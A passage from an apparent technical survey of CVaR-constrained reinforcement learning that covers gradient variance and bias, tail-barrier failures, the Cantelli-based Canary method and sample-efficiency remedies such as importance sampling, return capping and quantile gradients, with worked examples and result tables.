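where s is the episode's score. The agent estimates g by averaging x = s × (C − η)+ / ε over N episodes. Suppose η is the VaR and exactly a fraction ε of episodes cost more than η. For a policy with one parameter, let m be the average of s × (C − η) over those tail episodes, and S the average of its square. In every other episode x is 0, so

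E[x] = ε × m/ε = m, and E[x²] = ε × S/ε² = S/ε.

The variance of the estimate is therefore (S/ε − m²)/N. Dividing by m² gives the relative variance:

relative variance = (1/(εN)) × (S/m²) − 1/N.

An average square is never smaller than the square of the average, so S/m² is at least 1 and the relative variance is at least (1 − ε)/(εN). This lower bound holds for every policy. Tangri and Calliess derive it for policies with many parameters, using squared vector lengths in place of squares. If S/m² stays bounded as ε shrinks, the relative variance grows like 1/(εN).

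At N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound on the relative variance is 0.099, so the standard error is at least 31% of the gradient. Real gradients are noisier because the score varies between tail episodes. Suppose the excess cost is exponentially distributed, and the score is independent of it with a standard deviation three times its mean. Then S/m² = 2 × 10 = 20, so the relative variance is about 2. The standard error is then 1.4 times the gradient, and the estimate has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

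For the standard error to be half the size of the gradient, the relative variance must be 0.25, so this policy needs about 20/0.25 = 80 tail episodes per update. Collecting them takes 1,600 episodes in total at ε = 0.05, 8,000 at ε = 0.01 and 80,000 at ε = 0.001.

Noise in the CVaR estimate also causes errors in the updates to the multiplier λ. If costs are exponential with mean 10, the VaR at ε = 0.05 is 30 and the CVaR is 40. If the limit is 35, the policy exceeds it by 5, but the CVaR estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.2 even if η is exactly right. In more than one update in five, the estimate falls below the limit and λ goes down when it should go up.

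Tangri and Calliess note an exception when costs are bounded. As ε shrinks, the cost of every tail episode approaches the maximum, so the CVaR itself can become easy to estimate. This exception doesn't apply to the gradient, so λ can change smoothly while the policy's cost gradient is mostly noise.

In the logs, high variance appears as a jagged CVaR curve and large differences between runs that use the same settings but different random seeds. A more direct test is to split a batch in half and compute the cost gradient from each half. If the two gradients' directions are no more alike than two random directions would be, the batch is too small.

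### Bias from using the same batch twice

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, gave a widely used estimator that needs no separate threshold variable. It sorts the batch by cost, takes the cost at rank εN as the threshold, and weights the score of each episode above the threshold by how far its cost exceeds it. The gradient estimate is biased because the threshold is computed from the same episodes it is compared with.

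With 20 episodes and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the cost of the worst episode. No episode exceeds it, so the estimated gradient is 0 in every batch. With 1,000 episodes and ε = 0.01, the threshold is the cost of the tenth-worst episode. Nine episodes exceed it, but the formula divides by ten, so the estimate is about 10% too small on average. Using the eleventh-highest cost as the threshold removes this shrinkage. This choice is equally valid because every η between the tenth- and eleventh-highest costs minimises F for the batch.

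Tamar, Glassner and Mannor prove that the bias goes to zero as the batch size N grows, at least as fast as 1/√N, and *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) restates both results. Their proof that training converges requires the batch to keep growing. With step sizes of 1/i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes at iteration i is enough, or about 2,300 episodes at iteration 1,000.

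The CVaR estimate is also biased, always downwards. For any fixed η, the batch version of F is correct on average. But the CVaR estimate is the minimum of this noisy curve over η, which is, on average, no higher than the minimum of the true curve. For the exponential costs above, whose true CVaR is 40.0, the average estimate is 36.0 from 20 episodes, 39.0 from 100 and 39.9 from 1,000. With a limit of 38 and batches of 20, λ would tend to fall while the policy violated the constraint. In practice, this bias shows up as a higher CVaR on a large set of fresh episodes than in the training log.

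Carrying the threshold η over from earlier iterations, as the algorithm of Chow and colleagues does, avoids both biases because η does not depend on the current batch. But η can then lag behind the policy.

A more serious error is to leave out the threshold and apply the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor show this with a normal distribution and a tail fraction of 0.5. In terms of costs, let C be normal with mean μ and variance 1. Raising μ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the threshold, the formula gives 1 + 0.80μ, which is about 9 when μ = 10 and negative when μ is below −1.25, as can happen when the cost is a negated reward. Using more episodes does not correct the error, because the estimate converges to 1 + 0.80μ instead of 1.

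### Learning only from bad episodes

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identify a fault they call blindness to success. Their example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is present and demands an exponentially distributed payment with an average of 32.

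The agent loses 6.4 points on average when it crosses the zone, so the short path has the best mean. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the loss averages about 76 points, so a longer path around the zone has the better CVaR. An agent that maximises CVaR by the standard method does not learn to take the longer path, because the worst 5% of a batch consists of episodes in which it met a guard or never reached the target. Episodes in which it reached the target by the long path are not in the tail, so they never affect the update.

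The update makes bad episodes less likely, but it doesn't indicate what to do instead. Suppose a policy uses softmax to choose between the short path (60%), wandering (39%) and the long path (1%), and every tail episode took the short path. Lowering the probability of the short path raises the softmax input for wandering 39 times as much as the input for the long path, so the agent mostly moves towards whatever it already does often.

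Greenberg and colleagues studied CVaR as the objective. The problem is milder when CVaR is a constraint, because the reward term still uses every episode and a successful long path earns its 16 points. Logging the success rates of both the whole batch and the tail can reveal the problem. If successes keep appearing in the batch but never in the tail, and the overall success rate does not rise, they are not affecting the update.

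### When the tail is flat

The gradient can also be exactly zero, as in the earlier choice between a risky arm and a sure one. This happens whenever more than a fraction ε of episodes share the same worst cost, because every excess over the VaR is then 0. In the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, for instance, the gradient for a 5% tail is zero if 10% of episodes reach the maximum cost of 1,000.

Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. In one of their maze runs, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low return. They prove that if a share β > ε of episodes lies on the flat part, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

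n × e^(−2N(β − ε)²).

With ε = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the bound on the probability of escape is below 10⁻⁷ even over a million updates. Escape requires a batch in which fewer than a fraction ε of the episodes are on the flat part. At β = 0.10, the bound for one update is 0.14 with 400 episodes and 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 4,000. Larger batches therefore reduce variance but make escape less likely.

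Luo and Delage say that researchers often overlook the problem because they assume continuous rewards. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor make that assumption, and suggest adding a tiny amount of noise to discrete rewards so that their theorems apply. The noise doesn't help an agent with a flat tail, since it ranks equally bad episodes at random. They saw no difficulty in their own test on the game Tetris, where the reward was discrete, but they started from a policy that ordinary policy gradient had already trained, which avoided the problem.

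In a constrained problem, a simple fix is to cap η at ℓ. Any solution has η at most ℓ, so the cap excludes no feasible policy. Every episode that costs more than ℓ is then still penalized, even if all the tail episodes cost the same.

Without such a cap, λ climbs to its upper bound while the norm of the cost gradient stays near zero and the reward resembles an unconstrained agent's. Tangri and Calliess saw much of this pattern when they tuned CPPO on a small grid task. All 12 settings ended with a violation probability between 0.32 and 0.37 and a reward of about 1, and raising λ to its upper bound changed neither. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave no usable gradient at ε = 0.02, but they don't determine whether the tail was flat or contained too few episodes. Each batch had only 1,000 steps, so even if every episode took ten steps, the worst 2% would be two episodes.

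### A constraint built from the mean and variance

Most remedies keep CVaR and change how the agent samples episodes or assigns credit for them. Tangri and Calliess instead replace the tail with two statistics that use the whole batch. Their method, Canary, starts from Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ,

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

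(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

Equivalently, the limit ℓ must be at least μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1). At ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean.

Policy B has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1,900. At ε = 0.05, it meets the Cantelli constraint only if ℓ is at least 10 + √(19 × 1,900) = 200. The CVaR constraint requires ℓ to be at least 150, and the chance constraint requires at least 50. This ordering holds in general. The Cantelli constraint limits the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have, so every policy that meets it also meets the CVaR constraint.

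To train on the variance, the agent needs E[C²], which is not a sum of step costs as it stands. Canary adds the cost so far, y, to the state and uses

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ),

shown here without discounting. If the step costs are 2 and then 3, the terms are 4 and 9 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 21, which add up to 25. The agent can then estimate E[C²] with a critic and use CPO's trust-region update. If no allowed step meets the limit on the mean, the update uses CPO's fallback and only lowers the mean cost. If the mean is within reach but the Cantelli constraint is not, it reduces the Cantelli violation instead.

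Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound on violations during training to this constraint. The bound grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1, so it gave no guarantee in their experiments, which used undiscounted costs.

### How the three estimators scale

The derivation for CVaR applies to any statistic that is zero in most episodes. A chance constraint uses only episodes that exceed the limit, which occur with probability p. The mean and variance use every episode with a nonzero cost, which occurs with probability f. The table shows the scaling and an example with 1,000 episodes, ε = 0.01, p = 0.005 and f = 0.9.

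| Constraint | Relative variance grows like | Episodes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint (indicator) | 1/(pN) | 5 |
| CVaR | 1/(εN) | 10 |
| Cantelli | 1/(fN) | 900 |

This matches measurements on the grid task, where the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates rose as ε shrank, while that of the Cantelli estimates stayed flat.

The Cantelli constraint has this advantage only when costs are frequent. If the fraction f of episodes with nonzero cost is at most ε, the VaR is 0, and CVaR uses the same episodes as the Cantelli constraint. For example, if a robot incurs no cost until it crashes, and it crashes in 1% of episodes, the Cantelli constraint has no advantage at ε = 0.05.

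The result also assumes that the costs of the contributing episodes are not too unequal, so frequent costs alone don't make an estimate stable. Suppose a policy costs 1 in most episodes and 1,000 in one episode in a thousand. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, but the rare episodes account for nearly all of E[C²]. The relative variance of the estimate of E[C²] is about 1,000/N, the same as for estimating the probability of the rare event directly. Canary's estimates are stable for costs such as energy use, where the tail is an extension of ordinary variation, but much less stable for rare disasters among small costs.

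### Canary against CVaR methods at ε = 0.02

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on the same three tasks as CPPO and CVaR-CPO, again with 30 seeds each, and added CPO and PPO for comparison. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses, with a limit of 150. In PointGoal, a robot drives to targets while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, the grid task, each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 5.5.

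A seed counts as meeting the 2% tolerance if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 0.02. CPO used the indicator of a violation as its cost, and PPO had no constraint.

| Method | EcoAnt: seeds that met it | Reward | PointGoal: seeds that met it | Reward | IcyLake: seeds that met it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |
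| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 3% | 48 | 47% | 7.3 | 0% | 1.0 |
| CPO, indicator | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| PPO | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary met the tolerance most often on EcoAnt and IcyLake and tied with CVaR-CPO on PointGoal. Its reward was 94% lower than PPO's on EcoAnt and PointGoal, and 33% lower on IcyLake. It was also 34% lower than CVaR-CPO's on EcoAnt and 28% lower on IcyLake. The gap between Canary and CVaR-CPO on PointGoal is within the noise, since CVaR-CPO's reward of 6.4 has a standard error of 2.0. CPPO was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess tuned by search, so its poor results are not due to a lack of tuning.

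Canary's average violation probabilities were 0.002, 0.011 and 0.016, and the EcoAnt figure was only a tenth of the tolerance. Less noisy estimates and a much stricter constraint could each explain its reliability, and the experiments don't separate the two. On EcoAnt, the violation probability fluctuated far less under Canary than under CVaR-CPO, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 against 0.0168. On IcyLake, where the lower variance of the Cantelli estimates is documented, the standard deviations were almost equal, at 0.0071 and 0.0075, so Canary's better record there is due more to its lower average violation probability than to steadier training.

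A fairer comparison would tighten CVaR-CPO's limit until the method met the tolerance as often as Canary, and then compare rewards. CVaR-CPO's violation probability on EcoAnt was only about twice the tolerance, so tightening the limit moderately might have been enough.

Canary also failed to meet its own constraint on EcoAnt and PointGoal, where every seed ended above the Cantelli limit. The constraint requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below ℓ, but the median policy's was only 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The violation probabilities were still low because the inequality allows for distributions far worse than the real ones. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended strictly inside the constraint, so they gave up more reward than even the Cantelli constraint required.

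The same measurements show how badly a Gaussian can underestimate the tail. On EcoAnt, it predicts a violation probability of around 10⁻⁹ at 6.1 standard deviations, and the observed rate was about two million times higher. On PointGoal, it predicts around 10⁻⁷ at 5.0 standard deviations, and the observed rate was about 30,000 times higher. This matters for WCSAC and similar methods because they use a Gaussian formula. At ε = 0.02, the formula is satisfied once the limit is 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, a policy that only just satisfies it could still exceed the limit in up to 14.6% of episodes.

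## Getting more learning from the same number of episodes

The Cantelli constraint avoids the shortage of tail episodes by limiting a quantity other than CVaR. Other methods keep CVaR and change which episodes the agent samples, how it assigns credit within them, or what kind of policy it trains. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods to maximise the CVaR of reward. None of the experiments described here includes a cost limit, so we can only infer from a method's mathematics whether it would also work for a constraint.

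### Sampling bad episodes more often

Suppose a simulator sets at the start of each episode whether a sensor fails. The sensor fails in 2% of episodes, and Policy B's costs of 300 all come from these failures. In 1,000 episodes, the agent encounters about 20 failures.

With importance sampling, the designer makes faults more common in the simulator, then weights each episode to correct for the change. The weight is the true probability of the episode's conditions divided by their probability in the simulator. If the simulator produces faults in 10% of episodes, an episode with a fault has a weight of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, and one without a fault has a weight of 0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09. At η = 50, the weighted average excess is still 0.10 × 0.2 × 250 = 5, so F is still 150, but the estimate now uses 100 faults instead of 20.

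Estimating the average reward requires the same weights, and the estimate becomes noisier as faults make up more of the batch. The last column of the table gives the number of ordinary episodes that would give an estimate of about the same accuracy.

| Fault rate in the simulator | Faults per 1,000 episodes | Weight of a fault | Standard error of the average excess | Equivalent episodes for reward |
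|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (true rate) | 20 | 1 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.2 | 9.5% | 930 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.04 | 3.2% | 520 |

Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the agent could sample only tail episodes, the variance of the CVaR gradient would fall to at most ε times its usual value. At ε = 0.01, that is at least a hundredfold reduction. The gain in practice is smaller because the simulator controls only some of the randomness. The policy's random actions also produce bad episodes, and changing the simulator's settings can't make those episodes more common.

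The designer may not know which conditions cause the worst returns, and those conditions can change as the policy improves. Greenberg and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method. In each batch of 400 episodes, 80 draw their conditions from the true distribution and 320 from the sampler's current distribution. The sampler then refits its distribution to the conditions of the worst episodes, using the importance weights. If 75% of the worst episodes in the first batch of their maze met a guard, the sampler would raise the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.75. The 80 ordinary episodes let the agent keep training on conditions that the sampler no longer draws.

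The CeSoR algorithm also relaxes the tail fraction early in training. The fraction starts at 1, which gives the ordinary average, and falls linearly to ε over the first 80% of training. If ε is 0.05, the fraction is still 0.525 at 40% of training. Successful episodes therefore reach the optimiser before the tail narrows.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the method combined the sampler with the relaxed tail fraction. Training with the sampler alone still ignored the agent's successes. The relaxed tail fraction alone let the agent learn from them, but it learned the short, guarded path. Starting from a policy already trained to maximize average return did not help the standard method, because that policy also takes the short path.

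The driving test had a more extreme tail. A car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes a random choice every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes contain hard braking. At ε = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and its policy avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral policy, trained on the average, had. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral policy even on CVaR.

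Importance weights correct any average, so they should also work for a cost constraint, but clipping them can distort the estimated cost. Greenberg and colleagues clip every weight to between 0.2 and 5 to keep training stable. If the simulator raised the fault rate from 2% to 50%, clipping would raise a fault's weight from 0.04 to 0.2. The estimated average excess would then be 25 instead of 5, and F would be 550 instead of 150, so λ would rise much too fast. A designer with a cost limit should keep the sampler in a range where no weights need clipping, which here means a fault rate of at most 10%.

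The threshold η has a similar problem, because CeSoR estimates it from the 80 ordinary episodes, and 1% of 80 is less than one episode. A constrained version can instead treat η as a slowly changing variable and update it using the weighted share of all 400 episodes that cost at least η.

If the tail fraction started at 1 and fell gradually, the CVaR limit would at first be a limit on the average. For Policy B, the constrained quantity would rise from 10 at a fraction of 1 to 20 at 0.5 and 150 at 0.05. λ would therefore have to keep increasing during the schedule, and the policy could violate the real limit until the end. Such violations are acceptable only in simulation. The schedule is also less necessary under a constraint, where blindness to success is a milder problem.

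### Charging the excess when the agent incurs it

In the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, the agent receives the penalty for exceeding η at the end of the episode. It can instead receive the penalty at the step that causes it. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) develops the reward version of this idea.

One method trains the agent to maximise the average of min(R, cap), so any return above the cap counts only as the cap. If the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, every policy that maximises this capped average provably also has the best CVaR. This is because the worst fraction ε of episodes can contribute at most ε times the best CVaR to the average, and each of the other episodes can contribute at most the cap. The best CVaR policy reaches both maxima, so any other maximiser must reach them too, which means it has the same CVaR.

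To get the cost version, set R = −C and the cap to −η:

min(−C, −η) = −max(C, η) = −η − (C − η)+.

The last term is the excess in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Let Kₜ be the total cost up to and including step t. The charge at step t is the increase in the excess at that step:

charge = (Kₜ − η)+ − (Kₜ₋₁ − η)+.

With η = 8 and step costs of 3, 4 and 5, the charges are 0, 0 and 4.

| Step | Cost | Total so far | Excess so far | Charge |
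|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The charges add up to 4, the episode's excess (12 − 8). The Lagrangian multiplies each charge by λ/ε, so at λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 the agent loses 8 units of reward at the third step. A fourth step with a cost of 2 would have a charge of 2.

With discounting, Kₜ is the discounted total, and the charge at step t must be divided by γᵗ, counting the first step as t = 0. For γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are 3, 3.6 and 4.05, which total 10.65. The excess is 2.65, so the charge at the last step is 2.65 / 0.81 = 3.27. Mead and colleagues' formula sums undiscounted rewards, although they train with a discount factor of 0.99, so it would need adjusting for a discounted limit.

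The total penalty per episode is unchanged, so this rewrites the constraint exactly for any fixed η. It improves credit assignment. If the agent exceeds its budget at step 3 of a 1,000-step episode and incurs no more cost, the penalty is not attributed to the 997 later actions. The critic also receives the penalty immediately.

For a given threshold, the expected gradient of the capped average is the ordinary CVaR gradient multiplied by ε, so capping does not change its direction. Mead and colleagues say that capping lets the agent use every episode, but most of that benefit has to come from the critic. Subtracting a single average from every episode's excess would reduce the variance by only about 2.5% at ε = 0.05, assuming an exponential excess that is independent of the score. A critic given the state and the remaining budget can reduce the variance much more. If it predicts an excess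 of 2 and the episode ends within budget, the actions that avoided the overrun are credited with a reduction of 2, even though the episode never entered the tail.

Mead and colleagues compared capping with the standard CVaR gradient and with a version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes. In a maze with continuous positions and ε = 0.05, all six capping runs learned the path with the best CVaR. Of the six PPO runs, two learned that path, one learned the risky path, and three never reached the goal. In a maze with discrete positions, both methods found the right path, but capping needed about half as many steps. The two methods performed similarly on a road-navigation task, except for two of the eight PPO runs, which failed and do not appear in the main plot.

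These results depend heavily on the cap. The VaR of the best policy is unknown during training, so the method moves the cap towards the VaR of each new batch and never lets it fall below a minimum. Mead and colleagues usually set this minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. On a modified Lunar Lander task, that minimum did not work reliably, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead. Training that policy took 400,000 steps, on top of the main run's 1.5 million. In both mazes, the worst minimum was the VaR of the best policy, the value to use according to the theorem. A high cap made the short path attractive early on, and the agent stopped exploring.

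A cost limit removes most of this guesswork, because η is already a variable in the joint problem and has no useful values above ℓ. The maze results suggest starting η at ℓ and letting it fall, since a low cap on reward corresponds to a high threshold on cost. But at η = ℓ, F is at least ℓ, so λ can only rise, and the designer should hold it fixed until η has settled. This starting rule is untested, unlike the per-step charge, which can be shown by algebra to be equivalent to the original penalty.

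### Reweighting costs by the chance of a bad ending

Kim and Min (2024), as summarised by Luo and Delage, spread the tail signal differently. A network learns to predict the probability that the episode will end in the tail, given the state and the reward so far. The agent then multiplies each step's reward by this probability and trains as usual.

The cost version would weight each step's cost by the predicted probability that C exceeds η. At the end of the episode, it would subtract η times the final prediction, because the constraint uses C − η. Suppose the predictions after the three steps above are 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The weighted costs are 0.3, 1.6 and 5, which add up to 6.9, and subtracting 8 leaves −1.1. The true excess is 4. The two figures agree only on average over many episodes, and only if the predictor is accurate.

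The predictor also needs the cost of the step it reweights as an input. Suppose a one-step task costs 100 with probability 0.05. A predictor given only the starting state outputs 0.05, so the average weighted cost is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, but the tail's true contribution is 5. In Luo and Delage's formula, the predictor's inputs do not include the current step's reward.

In their experiments, predictive reweighting gained reward at first in a maze and then failed, and it learned no reasonable policy on Lunar Lander. They attribute the maze failure to the difficulty of learning the predictor. For a constraint, the per-step charge serves the same purpose without a learned predictor, so there is little reason to prefer predictive reweighting.

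### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo et al. (2024) build the policy by combining a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. The risk-neutral part can learn from every episode, and only the adjustable part depends on the tail. This helps most when the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies agree in most states, as they might for a car that needs to drive differently only near a school.

The mixture can fail when the two policies conflict. On Mead and colleagues' Lunar Lander task, landing on the right earns a bonus of 70 plus noise with a standard deviation of 100, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left, but the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. On a version without the bonus, Luo and Delage found that the mixture improved only marginally on the standard CVaR gradient. On a pendulum-balancing task, the mixture learned faster than the standard gradient but more slowly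 than the other methods.

A mixture could be trained under a cost limit, but the gain would probably be smaller, because the Lagrangian's reward term already uses every episode. The weight on the risk-neutral part must also be able to reach zero. Suppose that part always takes a shortcut where 20% of trips have a cost of 300, and the mixture always gives it a weight of at least 0.1. Then at least 2% of episodes have a cost of 300, so the CVaR at ε = 0.05 is at least 0.02 × 300 / 0.05 = 120. The mixture would therefore exceed a limit of 100 however the other part was trained.

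### Adding quantile gradients

Because CVaR is an average of VaRs, Luo and Delage can write the objective as a weighted sum of two expressions for the same number:

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average VaR over tail fractions from 0 to ε).

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, changes only how the agent estimates the gradient, not what it optimises. The advantage of the second expression is that VaR has its own Bellman equation, so a critic can learn VaR from every step of every episode.

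In terms of cost, the critic learns v(s, β), the level that the remaining cost from state s exceeds with probability β. At the start of an episode, the agent draws β at random between 0 and ε. Suppose it draws 0.02, and the critic's estimate of v(s, 0.02) at the starting state is 50. The first step costs 20, which leaves 30. If the critic estimates that the remaining cost from the new state exceeds 30 with probability 0.06, the step has tripled the estimated chance that the total cost exceeds 50. The action gets an advantage of 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04, and the agent continues with β = 0.06.

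The agent learns that the action was risky even if the rest of the episode goes well, whereas with the standard CVaR gradient it would learn nothing from such an episode.

Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks with ten seeds each and only 20 episodes per update, so the tail contained two episodes in the maze (ε = 0.1) and four in the other two tasks (ε = 0.2). In the maze, the standard gradient failed because the tail was flat, and return capping found the safe path in only some runs. The new method found it quickly and consistently. On Lunar Lander, it was the only method that landed on the left almost every time, and on the pendulum task it earned a high return while avoiding the noisy region.

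The maze comparison was probably unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage set the cap to the best policy's VaR, which was the worst of the three settings in Mead and colleagues' own maze tests. The advantage over the standard gradient is better supported.

The method is weaker for small tail fractions because a critic with 50 evenly spaced levels has only two or three in a 5% tail, and it can't predict a disaster that has never appeared in its data. It is unknown whether the quantile updates converge to the best memoryless policy. Luo and Delage note that shrinking ω to zero during training restores the convergence properties of the ordinary CVaR gradient.

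For a constrained problem, the same combination, multiplied by λ, could replace the CVaR part of the Lagrangian's policy gradient. This substitution follows from the identity between CVaR and the average VaR, but it is untested. The update to λ should still use the measured costs of complete episodes, because an error in the critic would otherwise loosen the limit.

### Exploring actions whose tail is uncertain

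The agent can also waste episodes by repeating actions it already understands. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati et al., 2019) makes the agent favour actions it has rarely tried. The agent learns the distribution of returns for each action, then moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The amount is c/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant.

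If an action has Policy B's costs and c = 0.2, then after 100 tries the method removes a probability of 0.02 from the worst outcomes. This eliminates every cost of 300, so the CVaR at ε = 0.05 appears to be 50. After 10,000 tries, the method removes only 0.002, and the CVaR appears to be 140, close to the true 150. An untested action therefore looks safe until the agent has evidence against it.

Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a finite MDP and a large enough c, these estimates are at least as favourable as the truth with high probability. They do not prove this for learning a policy. In three simulated tasks at ε = 0.25, their method found good policies faster than random exploration. In one task, insulin dosing, they tuned the method on one simulated patient and tested it on three others, where the share of training episodes with a severe high or low in blood sugar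 fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4%, and from 3.3% to 1.7%.

They also tried the constrained actor-critic method of Chow and Ghavamzadeh and could not make it perform well even on their simplest task. They mention its many settings, including three learning-rate schedules and the initial multipliers.

Theory for this kind of exploration is still weak. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, prove a bound on the reward lost while learning to optimise a VaR. The bound grows by a factor of at least 2 with each step in the episode, which compounds to at least a million over 20 steps. The result does not cover CVaR or constraints.

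Under a cost limit, optimism makes the agent underestimate its risk. With a limit of 100, Policy B would look acceptable after 100 tries and unacceptable only later. The agent can therefore use the optimistic estimates to explore, but must not use them to set λ. Keramati and colleagues intend their method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, and a constrained version should be limited to the same settings. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses the constrained case.

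### What to try first

The per-step charge is the best starting point for any simulator and any budget because it leaves the constraint unchanged and needs only the running total of cost. The critic should take the remaining budget as an input, and η should be capped at ℓ. The next step depends on whether the designer can control the conditions that lead to bad episodes and on the number of tail episodes in each update (ε times the batch size).

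| Control over the conditions? | Tail episodes per update | Next method to try |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any number | Importance sampling, with weights that need no clipping |
| No | 80 or more | None, unless the gradient is still noisy |
| No | 2 to 80 | Quantile gradients |
| No | Fewer than 2 | A larger tail fraction |

The figure of 80 is only a rough guide because it comes from the earlier example with an exponential excess. If the cost gradients from the two halves of a batch already agree, another method will add little. The evidence for quantile gradients covers only two to four tail episodes per update, at tail fractions of 0.1 and 0.2.

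Importance sampling helps most when ε is small. With 400 episodes and ε = 0.01, an update has four tail episodes. A simulator that can make the conditions that lead to tail episodes ten times as common could provide about forty. If the designer can't identify those conditions, the cross-entropy sampler can search for them, but only among the settings that the simulator exposes.

On a physical robot with a budget of 1,000 episodes, ε = 0.01 gives about ten tail episodes in all of training, and no method here can make up for so few. The designer can instead train at ε = 0.1, which gives about 100, and tighten the limit to compensate. When costs are never negative, the CVaR at 0.01 is at most ten times the CVaR at 0.1, so keeping the CVaR at 0.1 within ℓ/10 guarantees that the CVaR at 0.01 is within ℓ. This limit is usually much stricter than necessary, but the designer can start with it and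 loosen it as fresh test episodes accumulate.

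## Constraining spectral and other coherent risk measures

CVaR gives every episode in the worst fraction ε the same weight and gives all other episodes no weight, which does not suit every task. At ε = 0.05, Policy B has a CVaR of 150, and so do two quite different policies. One matches B except that it costs 50 whenever B costs 0, which raises the mean cost from 10 to 55. The other costs 1,500 in 0.5% of episodes and nothing otherwise. A CVaR limit of 150 accepts all three. However, a designer who pays for everyday wear would want to reject the policy that always costs at least 50, and one who fears a disaster would want to reject the policy that can cost 1,500.

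### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure lets the designer choose the weights. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, credit the idea to a 2002 paper by Carlo Acerbi. In terms of tail fractions p, the measure is a weighted average of VaRs:

ρ(C) = ∫₀¹ w(p) × VaR_p(C) dp.

The weights w(p) must be nonnegative, average 1, and never increase with p, so that a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case with w(p) = 1/ε for p ≤ ε and 0 for larger p.

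Suppose w is 10.5 for the worst 5% of episodes and 0.5 for the rest. These weights form two stacked blocks. The lower block has height 0.5 and covers every episode, so it contributes half the mean. The upper block has height 10 and covers the worst 5%, so it contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times the CVaR. For Policy B the result is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 150 = 80.

Any step function of weights splits up in the same way. A block of height h over the worst fraction p contributes hp times the CVaR at p, and these multipliers add up to 1. A smooth w is the limit of step functions with more and more steps, so every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs and is coherent because they are. If w could rise with p, some blocks would have negative height and the argument would fail.

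Kim and colleagues also use a power measure, with weights (1 − p)^(1/ε − 1) / ε. When 1/ε is a whole number n, the measure equals the expected highest cost among n independent episodes. This makes it easier to explain to a user than most risk measures. For Policy B at ε = 0.05, the expected highest cost among 20 episodes is 127.

To train under a spectral limit, the designer gives each CVaR in the mixture its own threshold. The half-and-half measure needs only one:

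0.5 × E[C] + 0.5 × (η + E[(C − η)+] / 0.05) ≤ ℓ.

The penalty on an episode becomes λ × [0.5C + 10(C − η)+], so every costly episode now affects the update. This helps when the tail is flat, as in the earlier choice between a risky arm and a sure one, because the mean still falls as the policy moves towards the sure arm.

The mixture also allows trade-offs that a designer may not want. A policy with a cost of exactly 80 in every episode meets a limit of 80, as Policy B does. Separate limits of 10 on the mean and 150 on the CVaR would rule out the constant-cost policy, but they require a second multiplier.

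### Entropic and semideviation measures

The entropic risk measure (ERM) averages the exponential of the cost and then takes a logarithm:

ERM(C) = (1/β) × log E[e^(βC)], with β > 0.

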